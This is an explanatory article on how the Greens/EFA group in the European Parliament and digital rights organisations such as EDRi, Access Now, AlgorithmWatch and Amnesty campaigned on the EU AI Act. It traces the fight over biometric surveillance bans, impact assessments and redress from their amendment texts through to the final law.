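# How the Greens/EFA group and digital rights organisations worked together on the EU AI Act

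## The group, the organisations and the law they wanted to change

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It forbids some uses of AI, sets conditions for others and leaves the rest unregulated. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated over it for three years, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

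During those years the Greens/EFA group in Parliament worked with several digital rights organisations, which are non-profit groups that campaign on privacy, surveillance and automated decisions. The main ones were European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International. The Greens/EFA group brings together Green parties and the European Free Alliance, and at the time it also included a handful of Pirate Party members. The group and the organisations all thought the Commission's text was too weak on fundamental rights and wanted to keep facial recognition out of public places. Much of the evidence about their cooperation comes from their own press releases and annual reports, and they had an interest in showing results.

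### What the Commission proposed

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the category decided what the law would demand. Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, described four levels. At the top stood "unacceptable" risk, where the Commission wanted to ban four practices:

- subliminal manipulation
- exploiting vulnerable people, such as those with disabilities
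- social scoring by public authorities
- "real-time" remote biometric identification (RBI) by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, except in a limited number of cases

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. It is "real-time" if done live and "post" if done later on recordings.

The second level covered high-risk systems, which were either safety components of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices or systems used in one of eight listed areas, including law enforcement. Companies had to meet requirements on risk management, testing, data, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity before putting these systems on the market. Chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition fell into a third, "limited risk" level with a few transparency duties. All other systems carried no new obligations.

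Much of the later argument was about moving a technology from one level of regulation to another. The Commission had put emotion recognition in the same class as chatbots, for example, while the organisations wanted it banned. A ban ends a use, whereas a high-risk duty allows it but requires somebody to test, document or supervise it first. An exemption takes a particular user or purpose out of a rule that would otherwise apply, and it can make either a ban or a duty largely ineffective. A ban's effect also depends on its scope. The proposed ban on live RBI did not cover private companies or police searches of recorded footage, and its exceptions allowed the police to use live identification in some cases.

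The proposal also placed most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system, and far fewer on the "user" (called the "deployer" in the final Act), such as a police force or welfare office that runs the system.

### From proposal to law

Only the Commission can draft an EU law of this kind. Parliament and the Council then amend the draft on an equal footing and have to agree on a single text. Outsiders could first comment in 2020, when the Commission ran a public consultation before any draft existed, and again once the proposal was out. AlgorithmWatch sent its comments on the proposal in August 2021.

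In Parliament, the committees on the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) handled the bill jointly. Each had a rapporteur, the member who leads the work on a bill. IMCO's was Brando Benifei, an Italian from the social democratic S&D group, and LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. The political groups named shadow rapporteurs to negotiate on their behalf. Those for Greens/EFA were Kim van Sparrentak in IMCO and Sergey Lagodinsky in LIBE (Greens/EFA, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, 2023).

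Benifei and Tudorache (2022) set out their own changes in *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation* on 20 April 2022, and other members tabled theirs afterwards. Tabling an amendment takes little effort, but the amendment has no effect unless a majority votes for it. For an organisation that had already drafted legal text, suggesting amendments for members to table was the easiest way to take part in the process. According to EDRi's *Annual Report* (2023), the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs tabled some amendments that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, an EDRi member, had suggested.

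The groups then bargained for several months over which ideas to keep, and reached a common position on 27 April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act: a step closer to the first rules on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the two committees approved the result in May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and that it had a much longer list of bans than the Commission's. On 14 June the full Parliament adopted it as its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals.

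Negotiations with the Council began the same evening in closed meetings, called trilogues because the Commission also takes part. The Council had settled its position in December 2022. Among other things, it narrowed the definition of AI and excluded national security, defence and military purposes, according to the European Parliament's procedural summary, *Artificial intelligence act*. Organisations outside the talks could write to the negotiators, brief the ones they knew and try to attract press attention. In July 2023 a coalition of 150 organisations wrote to the negotiators in EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023). Organisations had been more influential a year earlier, while members of Parliament were still deciding what to ask for.

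The trilogues took five rounds, from June to December, and ended in a three-day session that produced a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act: MEPs adopt landmark law*. The Council approved it on 21 May. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the high-risk rules, among other changes.

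### Seventy-two seats out of 705

Greens/EFA did not have the votes to pass any of this alone. On 1 May 2023, six weeks before the plenary vote, it held 72 of Parliament's 705 seats, or 10.2 per cent (Sabbati, 2023, *Parlament Europeu*). With every member voting, a majority would have needed 353 votes. S&D had 144 seats, Renew 101 and The Left 37, so if every member of all three groups had voted with the Greens, the total would have been 354, one more than needed.

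A demand that the group shared with the organisations needed the support of nearly all of the liberal Renew group, or else some of the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group with 176 seats. This also makes credit hard to assign, because anything the Greens had asked for that Parliament adopted also had the votes of several hundred members of other groups. The two rapporteurs who steered the text came from S&D and Renew, but Greens/EFA did have two negotiators in the talks between the groups, one from each committee.

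Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate, sat in the Greens/EFA group but was not one of its negotiators on the Act. The Pirates had only four members before the 2024 election, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Greens in the EU election*. Even so, they were the part of the group most visibly attached to the campaign against facial recognition. Reclaim Your Face, the coalition behind that campaign, named four members of Parliament as supporters on its website. Two were Pirates from Greens/EFA, Breyer and Marcel Kolaja of Czechia. The other two belonged to The Left, and one of them, Kateřina Konečná, was a shadow rapporteur on the Act. Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky were not on the list. Their absence proves little about how either of them negotiated, since a member can back a demand without publicly supporting the campaign, but it is a reason not to treat the group and the campaign as one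 body.

### The organisations and their two coalitions

EDRi is a network with an office in Brussels. In 2022 it had 47 member organisations, 15 staff and an income of €1.87 million, 82 per cent of it from foundation grants. Its main contribution was coordination. It could collect examples from national groups across Europe, turn them into a common position and have the members argue for it at home and in Brussels.

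Access Now, an international digital rights organisation and EDRi member, supplied much of the legal drafting. In 2022 it led the coalition's papers on updating the risk categories, on emotion recognition and on biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by bodily features), and it co-led the work on general-purpose AI and on the definition of AI.

AlgorithmWatch concentrates on automated decision-making. In its 2021 comments, it argued that the rules should depend on a system's impact on people and society, regardless of the technology used, and that every operator should assess that impact case by case. The second proposal was an early form of the demand for impact assessments that the whole coalition took up.

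Amnesty International is a general human rights organisation, far better known to the public than the other three. It signed the joint statement of November 2021 but did not help write it. By the spring of 2023, it was one of 14 organisations that drafted Amnesty's *European Parliament: Make sure the AI act protects peoples' rights!*, an appeal with 76 signatories ahead of Parliament's vote.

These organisations worked together in two coalitions, which are easy to confuse because EDRi led both. Reclaim Your Face started in 2020 and dealt only with biometric mass surveillance. EDRi and Access Now were among the organisations running it, and Amnesty and AlgorithmWatch were campaign partners. It was the more public of the two coalitions, with a petition and supporters on the streets.

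The second coalition dealt with the whole Act and had no brand of its own. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* calls the coalition's inner circle the "AI core group". The group worked together for more than three years under Sarah Chander, who was a senior policy adviser at EDRi for at least part of that time. Its members wrote papers with proposed amendments, 15 of them in 2022 by EDRi's count. The European Disability Forum, Fair Trials and PICUM, a network working on the rights of undocumented migrants, came from well outside digital rights and also helped to draft its positions.

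Some organisations found this kind of detailed legislative work difficult. The European AI Fund, which pays for civil society work on AI, reported that difficulties in the field included recruiting experts, formulating specific policy requests and finding the right moment to intervene. Some organisations also struggled with the law's structure, which resembles product safety legislation and relies heavily on technical standards. The fund was one of EDRi's donors, which is a reason for some caution about its praise for the coalition's effectiveness, though probably less about its list of problems.

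### The joint statement of November 2021

The coalition set out its programme in a statement seven months after the proposal and five months before the rapporteurs' draft. Ten organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, wrote it. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* listed 115 signatories at the launch, and by April 2023 there were 123. Signing takes little work, so these figures are a better measure of how many organisations agreed than of how much work each did.

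The full text, which appears in Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*, had nine goals:

1. Risk lists that the EU can update, including the list of bans.
2. More bans: on RBI in public places by anyone, live or on recordings and without exceptions; on emotion recognition; on predicting crime; and on certain kinds of profiling in immigration control.
3. Duties for the users of high-risk systems, above all a fundamental rights impact assessment before each deployment.
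4. A public register showing who uses which high-risk system, where and for what.
5. Rights for affected people, including a right to an explanation and a right to a remedy, with complaints open to public interest organisations.
6. Accessibility for people with disabilities, at every level of risk.
7. Disclosure of the energy and other resources that AI systems consume.
8. Technical standards confined to technical questions.
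9. Wider coverage and proper enforcement, including an end to the exemption for the EU's own large-scale IT systems.

The drafters called the risk-based approach "dysfunctional", but they asked to amend it rather than replace it. They objected that risk depends on where and how somebody uses a system, so nobody can fully determine it in advance. Under the proposal, the Commission could add new high-risk systems later, but only within the eight listed areas, and it had no equivalent way to add a ban. A harmful use that nobody had thought of in 2021 might therefore stay legal until the EU passed another law.

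The third goal rested on similar reasoning. A developer checking a product before sale cannot know how a particular police force will use it, or on whom. If only the developer has duties, nobody has to consider this. The drafters wanted the user to state in writing how it would use the product and which groups were likely to be affected, and to publish this in the register. They also argued that the proposal let private standard-setting bodies dominated by industry make political decisions, such as how to deal with bias.

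They addressed all this to Parliament, the Council and the national governments. Fanny Hidvégi, who led Access Now's European policy work, said the priority was "not to have an EU law on AI" but to have one that protects people's rights. This left room to oppose the final text if it fell short, a freedom that a parliamentary group negotiating a compromise eventually has to give up.

### What kind of alliance

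No evidence has come to light that Greens/EFA and the organisations had a formal agreement, a joint budget or shared staff. EDRi's list of donors for 2022 includes no political party or parliamentary group. Most of the money came from foundations such as Open Society and Ford, and technology companies including Mozilla and Apple gave about 6 per cent. The only EU body on the list, the European Data Protection Supervisor, gave less than €8,000.

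People did move between the digital rights organisations and the group. Kirsten Fiedler, previously EDRi's managing director, became a policy adviser to the Greens/EFA member Alexandra Geese in September 2019, according to *Kirsten Fiedler*, her speaker profile for the re:publica conference. A move like that makes contact easier and brings a shared vocabulary. But it came a year and a half before the Commission published its proposal, and Geese was not one of the group's negotiators on it.

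The alliance was therefore informal, and it consisted of publicly documented joint events, open letters, meetings, and draft amendments that members could table. Reclaim Your Face organisations from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium also took their case to Tudorache of Renew and to Benifei and Birgit Sippel of S&D, whose groups had the votes that the Greens lacked.

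## The campaign to ban biometric surveillance in public places

Greens/EFA and EDRi were campaigning together against facial recognition before the Commission proposed a law. On 3 December 2020, Greens/EFA held a webinar on how such systems amplify racial discrimination. The three expert panellists included Ella Jakubowska, who led EDRi's work on biometric technologies and helped to coordinate the newly launched Reclaim Your Face campaign. Breyer opened the discussion and Van Sparrentak closed it. In its invitation, *The Risks of Discrimination of Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020), the group called on the Commission to ban the technology, more than a year before the organisations asked members to amend the bill.

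### The group's study and map

On 25 October 2021 the group published a study of biometric surveillance in the EU, with an interactive map of where authorities were testing or using it. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, had commissioned the study from Francesco Ragazzi, an international relations scholar at Leiden University. According to Greens/EFA's *New study reveals alarming expansion of biometric mass surveillance in Europe* (2021), some public bodies had run experiments without legal authorisation, and government agencies had ignored or fought warnings from data protection authorities. Breyer stressed that many of the systems also worked badly. They produced many false matches, and one had classed hugs as suspicious behaviour.

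The launch webinar covered two of the cases, Zaventem airport in Brussels and Südkreuz railway station in Berlin. One speaker came from Digitale Freiheit, a German initiative. Greens/EFA's *Current practices of biometric mass surveillance in the EU* (2021) noted that the initiative had organised protests against the Berlin trial between 2017 and 2019.

It is less clear whether the organisations made much use of the study. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, republished the press release. But the following May, when 53 organisations including Statewatch and Digitale Freiheit wrote to members of Parliament, they supported their claims about surveillance in Europe with Reclaim Your Face's own research. The Greens/EFA group and the organisations seem to have gathered similar evidence in parallel. The group did help to publicise the campaign's petition by mentioning it in the press release.

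### Three gaps and five demands

Reclaim Your Face took credit for the ban in the Commission's draft, but thought that three gaps made it badly incomplete. The campaign set out what they would mean in practice in EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022):

- Searches of recorded footage, which the campaign considered far more common than live ones, could identify journalists or people seeking reproductive healthcare months after the event.
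- Local councils, supermarkets and universities could go on using the technology, because the ban applied only to the police.
- The exceptions were wide. They let the police use live identification to look for crime victims and missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of serious crimes.

The 53 organisations sent their letter on 10 May 2022, while members were preparing their amendments. Article 19 (2022), a freedom of expression organisation and one of the signatories, published the text. The first three demands were to extend the ban to all public and private actors, include "post" identification, and delete the exceptions, which would close the three gaps. The other two were to stop discriminatory or manipulative biometric categorisation and to "properly address the risks of emotion recognition". The last demand was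 softer than the joint statement of November 2021, which had called for a ban on emotion recognition.

The signatories also said that the ban would not cover unlocking a phone or passing through an electronic passport gate, because a person knowingly presents their face for these checks. They defined "remote" systems as cameras or devices placed so that they can scan many people, possibly without their knowledge, and added that a warning notice would not change this.

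That evening, Greens/EFA held a public event in Milan with the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights organisation that had signed the letter. Kolaja spoke for the group and two Hermes representatives spoke for Reclaim Your Face. The invitation, Greens/EFA's *Stop Biometric Surveillance* (2022), linked to EDRi's guide to influencing the Act. The matching dates suggest some coordination, though they may be a coincidence.

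Public support was the campaign's weak point. Its petition was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal procedure in which one million signatures oblige the Commission to respond. According to the letter of May 2022, the petition had just over 70,000 signatures, about 7 per cent of the target, after more than a year of collecting. In September the campaign still referred to "tens of thousands" of signatures.

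### What the group tabled

In June 2022 four Greens/EFA members, Van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky, Alexandra Geese and Alviina Alametsä, tabled amendments to Article 5, which lists the bans. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) records who signed each one. Amendment 1242 rewrote the opening words of the ban on biometric identification. Amendments 1248, 1259 and 1279 deleted the three exceptions, and four more deleted the conditions for police use, which would have had no purpose without the exceptions. Together these amendments corresponded to the first three demands in the letter.

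The group also proposed 15 new points for the list of bans. Breyer and Kolaja, the two Pirates on the campaign's list of supporters, co-signed 11 of them. They did not sign amendment 1242, but both of the group's official negotiators did. On this demand, the group was therefore closer to the campaign than the list of supporters suggests.

However, other political groups also asked for much of what the Greens/EFA group wanted. Ten separate amendments deleted the exception for crime victims and missing children, and the voting list marks them as identical. They came from members of The Left, the Greens, S&D, Renew and the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). Tudorache signed two of them.

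### Testing the campaign's count

On 14 September 2022, Reclaim Your Face announced that 177 MEPs from six of the seven political groups supported a stronger ban, and that 158 of them demanded a complete one. EDRi explained on the same page that only 24 MEPs had tabled amendments for a complete ban. The campaign reached 158 by also counting colleagues it considered those 24 to represent, because some of the 24 negotiated for their groups and some had tabled amendments in a group's name.

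The remaining members counted were 18 who wanted a full ban on live identification only and one who wanted to delete the exceptions. Therefore, 43 people had actually signed something.

The European Parliament's signature records support the smaller figures. Seven of the amendments to the ban's opening words have 24 different signatories between them: 12 from S&D, four each from Greens/EFA and The Left, three from Renew and one from ECR. Another 18 members, all from Renew, signed the weaker versions.

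The figure of 158 is harder to defend. The campaign did not list the colleagues it had counted, and the figure does not match the combined membership of the groups whose negotiators signed, since S&D, Greens/EFA and The Left had about 250 members between them. A negotiator's signature also does not determine how the rest of the group will vote on police powers. However, 43 probably understates support, because most amendments at this stage come from members of the committees in charge. Even 177 members would have been only half the number needed for a majority.

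The count was more useful for showing where the opposition was. Three members of the European People's Party (EPP) wanted to treat biometric identification as high-risk instead of banning it. Another 14 members, including both of the EPP's negotiators, accepted a ban in principle but wanted a looser one.

### Renew changes its mind

Tudorache's signature mattered more than any of the Greens', because a majority for the ban needed nearly all of Renew. Tudorache had earlier argued that facial recognition had a legitimate role in policing. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported that by September 2022 the rapporteur was saying that "the mood has changed" and that most of Renew now supported a ban. The reason Tudorache gave was that police exemptions would be very hard to control and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable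 for them.

Reclaim Your Face organisations had lobbied Tudorache directly, and the concern about control resembles their argument. But Renew also had committed opponents of facial recognition, such as its German negotiator Svenja Hahn, and in a non-binding resolution in 2021 Parliament had called for a ban on police mass surveillance using biometric data. The campaign may well have helped to persuade Renew, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

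Two months later the allies met in public. Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022) dates the meeting to 8 November 2022 and lists ten members as co-hosts: three from Greens/EFA, three from S&D, two from Renew and two from The Left. Twenty organisations attended on behalf of a coalition of 76. Breyer moderated, and five of the organisations gave presentations, starting with EDRi.

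According to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, the meeting ended with several commitments not to accept any deal with the Council that lacked a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Benifei promised to work in Parliament for a complete ban, covering private as well as public actors and recorded as well as live footage. Lagodinsky, the Green negotiator, was more guarded about the talks, saying that Renew agreed on the need for a ban but not yet on the need for a "catalogue", which he called "the new field of battle".

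Hahn asked the organisations to help Members of Parliament by building public pressure in the national capitals. The member states wanted these tools, and only Germany's government was against them, because of its coalition agreement. A network with members across Europe could build that pressure more easily than a parliamentary group in Brussels.

### The votes of May and June 2023

The committees voted in May 2023 on a text that met much of what the campaign had demanded. Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* welcomed a full ban on live identification in public places and a ban on most "post" identification. Computer Weekly reported that the remaining exception allowed the police, with a judge's approval, to search recordings when prosecuting serious crimes.

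The bill as a whole passed easily, but biometric identification was much more divisive. The voting list put the provisions on it in compromise amendment 11A, separate from the other bans. Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* gives a result of 57 to 36 with 10 abstentions. That is very probably the vote on this amendment, since the total of 103 members matches the vote on the whole bill. Breyer called it a "historic breakthrough", but objected that the text still allowed systems that watch people's behaviour in public and report anything "abnormal".

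The EPP tried to reopen the question before the plenary vote in June by tabling amendments to allow live identification, with judicial approval, in cases such as missing people, terrorist attacks and serious crimes. The party said the other groups had left it free to do so when they agreed the common text. The European Conservative reported that those groups denied this. The attempt failed, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*, and Parliament went into the trilogues asking for a ban without exceptions on live identification.

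### The argument over exceptions

The case for exceptions is politically strong. If a child has been abducted and the police have a photograph, a camera network that can recognise the child might save a life. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, defended the party's amendments on the grounds that the authorities should be able to use the technology in such emergencies. The French EPP member Geoffroy Didier was blunter in the plenary debate. Agence Europe quoted him accusing the left and centre of refusing to use AI "to protect children, catch criminals and protect us from terrorism", and of putting ideology before safety.

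Several governments wanted to allow more biometric surveillance than the Commission had proposed. France regarded facial recognition as necessary for public safety, and draft changes from the Council in September 2022 would have let the police use it live against any "substantial threat" to critical infrastructure.

The campaigners' main reply was that, to find one missing person, a live system has to scan the face of everyone who walks past and compare it with that person's. The cameras and software also have to be in place before the emergency, and once they are, a government can use them for other purposes. This is why Reclaim Your Face described the exceptions as a "blueprint" for mass surveillance. In the letter, the organisations added that the exceptions came close to providing a legal basis for practices that data protection law should already prohibit.

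Accuracy was a secondary argument. The organisations cited wrongful arrests and the Greens' study cited false matches, both of which better software could reduce. Sippel, of S&D, said at the November meeting that even an error-free system would be unacceptable. For people who hold this view, a judge's approval does not solve the problem, because the judge authorises a search for one person but the system scans everyone else too.

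The reply's weakness is that it offers nothing to the family of the missing child. The campaigners could say that people would certainly lose anonymity in return for unproven benefits. The EPP could answer that Parliament was ruling out the attempt even in the clearest cases.

### What became law

The exceptions came back in the trilogues. Article 5 of the final Act bans live identification by the police in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

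- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify a person suspected of one of 16 types of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

This keeps the structure of the Commission's draft but tightens the conditions. The draft used a list of 32 types of crime and a sentence threshold of three years. Under the final text, the police must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can start at once and apply within 24 hours. The exceptions also apply in a country only if it passes a law allowing them, so the national organisations could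 still campaign on the issue after the Act was finished. The final text is looser in one respect, since it allows searches for any missing person and not only for potential victims of crime.

The Act classes "post" identification systems as high-risk rather than banning them. Police searching for a suspect must obtain approval beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are first identifying a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The search must relate to a specific offence. Parliament had wanted to require that the offence be serious, but the Act does not.

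None of the first three demands in the letter became law in full. The ban still has exceptions and leaves out recorded footage and private companies, although data protection law applies to both. The campaign did better on the related practices, where the Commission had proposed no bans.

| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with three narrower but still substantial exceptions |
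| "Post" identification | High-risk | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk, with approval rules for police |
| Emotion recognition | Transparency duty; high-risk in policing and migration | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Transparency duty | Banned if based on sensitive characteristics | Banned for inferring race, beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation; exemption for law enforcement |
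| Predictive policing | High-risk | Banned for individuals and places | Banned for individuals, if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | No specific rule | Banned | Banned |

The ban on scraping survived best. Scraping here means collecting face images in bulk from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database. Dozens of members had proposed bans on such databases or on police use of them, and campaigners had the company Clearview AI in mind.

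In most of the other losses, the Council's side accepted bans on use by employers and schools but not by the police and border authorities. Emotion recognition is the clearest example. An employer may not use it to monitor whether staff seem bored, but a border guard may use it on an asylum seeker, subject to the high-risk rules. The organisations had most wanted protection in cases like the asylum seeker's, where the person has the least power to refuse.

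### A historic step or a devastating precedent

The allies reacted very differently to the deal that negotiators reached in December 2023. Greens/EFA welcomed it as a historic step. Amnesty International said that its failure to ban public mass surveillance set a "devastating global precedent", and argued that no safeguards could prevent the harm that facial recognition does to human rights. Breyer, who had coordinated the Greens/EFA campaign for a ban, sided with the critics.

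The Greens/EFA group and Amnesty were partly judging different things. The group was judging the entire law, including new bans and duties that it had helped to negotiate and that the Commission had not proposed, while Amnesty was judging the response to its demand for a ban without exceptions, which was not met. Members of Parliament could not in practice separate the two when they voted in March 2024, because rejecting the police exceptions meant rejecting the whole Act, including its bans on face scraping and on emotion recognition at work.

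The members at the November 2022 meeting had promised to refuse any deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The Act does contain something called a ban, so a negotiator could claim to have kept that promise, but an organisation that had always regarded the exceptions as the main problem could just as reasonably say that Parliament had broken it.

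## From NGO drafts to amendments on duties, rights and exemptions

The organisations did more of their drafting on AI systems that would stay legal than on the bans, which attracted most of the publicity. Ten of the 15 issue papers they published in 2022 dealt mainly with the duties of companies and authorities, the rights of affected people and the scope of the law. They wrote these papers as ready-made amendments, so anyone can compare their wording with the amendments members of Parliament tabled and with the final law.

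### The issue papers

The organisations divided the work by expertise, as EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out. Access Now led the paper on updating the risk lists. AlgorithmWatch led two, one on telling the public which systems are in use and one on sustainability. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, led on transparency for the people affected, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) led on military and national security uses. EDRi named no lead for the papers on users' duties and on redress.

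EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a working draft, combines four of the papers. The nine organisations that produced it copied the layout of Parliament's own amendment forms, with the Commission's text in one column and the new text beside it. A member's assistant could paste in a whole article without drafting any legal text. The draft was unfinished, with several boxes still containing filler text copied from the first amendment.

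For user duties, the drafters relied on the joint statement's argument about developers and added the example of a facial authentication system in a shopping centre, which could meet every technical requirement in the Act and still subject shoppers to disproportionate surveillance. They also pointed to the Netherlands, where the interior ministry had already developed a human rights impact assessment for public authorities that use algorithms. They worried that if only providers had to deal with risks, large technology firms would end up setting the terms of public services.

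The drafters had noticed that the transparency rules in the Commission's text required a company to tell people that they were talking to a chatbot, but not that an AI system was assessing their CV or their claim for benefits. Data protection law did not fill the gap, because its specific rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by a machine, and in practice an official or a recruiter often makes the final decision with a system's help.

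### Four versions of the same duties

The closest match concerns a small duty in the NGO draft, which required users of high-risk systems to define, before use, the groups of people "likely to be affected". On 13 June 2022 Alviina Alametsä, one of the four Greens/EFA members behind the amendments on biometric bans, tabled amendment 2043, which required deployers to "identify" these groups before use. The text is in *Activities of Alviina ALAMETSÄ related to 2021/0106(COD)* on Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work. The phrase "likely to be affected" reappears in Parliament's position of June 2023, published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), and in Article 27 of the final Act.

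The larger demands changed more along the way.

| Demand | NGO draft | Greens/EFA amendments, June 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying affected groups | Users define them before use | Deployers identify them before use | Part of the impact assessment | Part of the impact assessment, so only for deployers that must do one |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | All users in the listed high-risk areas, before each deployment, with results published | The same, with some duties for providers too | Nearly all deployers in those areas, before first use; public bodies and the largest platforms publish a summary | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems, before first use |
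| Complaints and redress | Complaints, court action against authorities and users, compensation | The same, plus court action against providers and in-house complaint systems | Complaints, court action against authorities, right to an explanation | Complaints and a right to an explanation |
| Environmental reporting | Impact of each use, including energy, in the assessment | The same, plus energy-saving design and energy logs | Impact in the assessment, plus energy logs and a common reporting method | Energy figures for general-purpose models; standards and voluntary codes for other systems |

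The final Act kept the impact assessment but requires it of fewer deployers. A town council that uses AI to screen job applicants must carry one out, while a private company using the same product usually need not. The duty still covers the police, border authorities and welfare offices, whose use of AI worried the organisations most. The more serious loss may be the rule that a deployer could not use a system if it found no way to reduce the risks identified in the assessment. The NGO draft, the Greens' amendment and Parliament's text all included this rule. The final Act instead requires deployers to describe what they will do if the risks materialise.

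Even the original version had a weakness, since the body that wanted to use a system would also judge whether it was safe to use. To counter this, the draft required publication and gave equality bodies, consumer agencies and others six weeks to comment. Parliament kept the six weeks but excused small and medium-sized businesses. The final Act dropped the consultation requirement. Deployers send their results to the market surveillance authority, and public bodies also put a summary in an EU database.

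The final Act lets any person or organisation complain to an authority about a breach without having to show that it affected them, which gave public interest organisations much of the access they had asked for. But it does not include the right to an answer within three months that the NGO draft had proposed, and it creates no right to compensation. People harmed by a system have to rely on other laws, which the drafters had set out to change. The Act did more on Panoptykon's subject, requiring deployers of systems in the listed areas to tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, with special rules for the police.

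The environmental demands were weakened the most. AlgorithmWatch's paper had called for minimum reporting on all AI systems. The Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots, to document the models' energy consumption. For high-risk systems, it leaves energy use to technical standards and voluntary codes.

### Whose amendment did Parliament adopt?

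On the day of the plenary vote in June 2023, Greens/EFA announced that "thanks to the Greens/EFA Group" the Act would include safeguards on the environment and fundamental rights. Lagodinsky said the group had added several obligations, including the impact assessment.

The Greens/EFA group had asked for a duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Amendment 1671 inserted it as Article 9a, next to the rules on risk management, so Alametsä's list has no new Article 29a, where Parliament eventually put the duty. Much of the amendment came from the NGO draft, and four of its seven paragraphs are identical or nearly identical to that text. They bar use when nobody can reduce the risks, require a fresh assessment for each deployment, link the assessment to data protection assessments and cover the use of information from the provider. The group added a test of whether using the system was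 necessary and proportionate, and a requirement to repeat the assessment regularly. It replaced the six-week consultation with a general duty to consult.

However, Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* also includes a social democratic version, amendment 2079, a new Article 29a with its own impact assessment. The text, which Parltrack reproduces under another S&D member, also follows the NGO draft closely and is the version nearest to what Parliament adopted. Parliament copied its opening almost word for word and kept its demand for a "detailed plan" to reduce harm and its version of the six-week consultation.

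The Greens' contribution is visible in two places. The first is the last item in Parliament's list of what an assessment must contain, "the governance system the deployer will put in place", including complaint-handling and redress. This is point (j) of the Greens' amendment, word for word. It is also lettered (j) in Parliament's list, which has no point (i), suggesting that someone copied it without changing the letter. The second is Parliament's paragraph on combining the assessment with a data protection assessment, which is in the NGO draft and the Greens' amendment but not in the S&D amendment.

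The idea was also uncontroversial among the groups that formed the majority. When the committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, S&D argued for an impact assessment and several other groups agreed, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Benifei called it a crucial point missing from the Commission's proposal. As rapporteur, he was in a stronger position than any Green to put it into the text. Lagodinsky's claim is fair if it means the Greens helped to write the impact assessment, but S&D deserves at least as much credit for it.

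Van Sparrentak's claim about the environment is stronger. Amendment 1746, on Alametsä's list, would have required developers to design high-risk systems to reduce energy use and waste, and to include ways to measure and log their consumption. Parliament adopted a logging requirement for high-risk systems and repeated most of the amendment's wording in its article on foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models. S&D's amendment 1873 would instead have made providers publish energy figures and carbon footprints, so the design and logging provisions look much more like the Greens' work. Negotiators dropped most of these provisions in the trilogues, so the group's claim holds for Parliament's position but only to a small extent for the Act.

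### What shared wording can prove

Long passages with the same wording are good evidence of copying, and shared mistakes are stronger evidence. In its article on suing the user of a system, the NGO draft gives a right to anyone who thinks a user has infringed their rights "or has been subject to an AI system" that breaks the rules. The "has" in that phrase should be "have", because the subject of the clause is "they". Alametsä's amendment 2782 has the same error in the same place, which would be unlikely if two people had drafted the texts separately.

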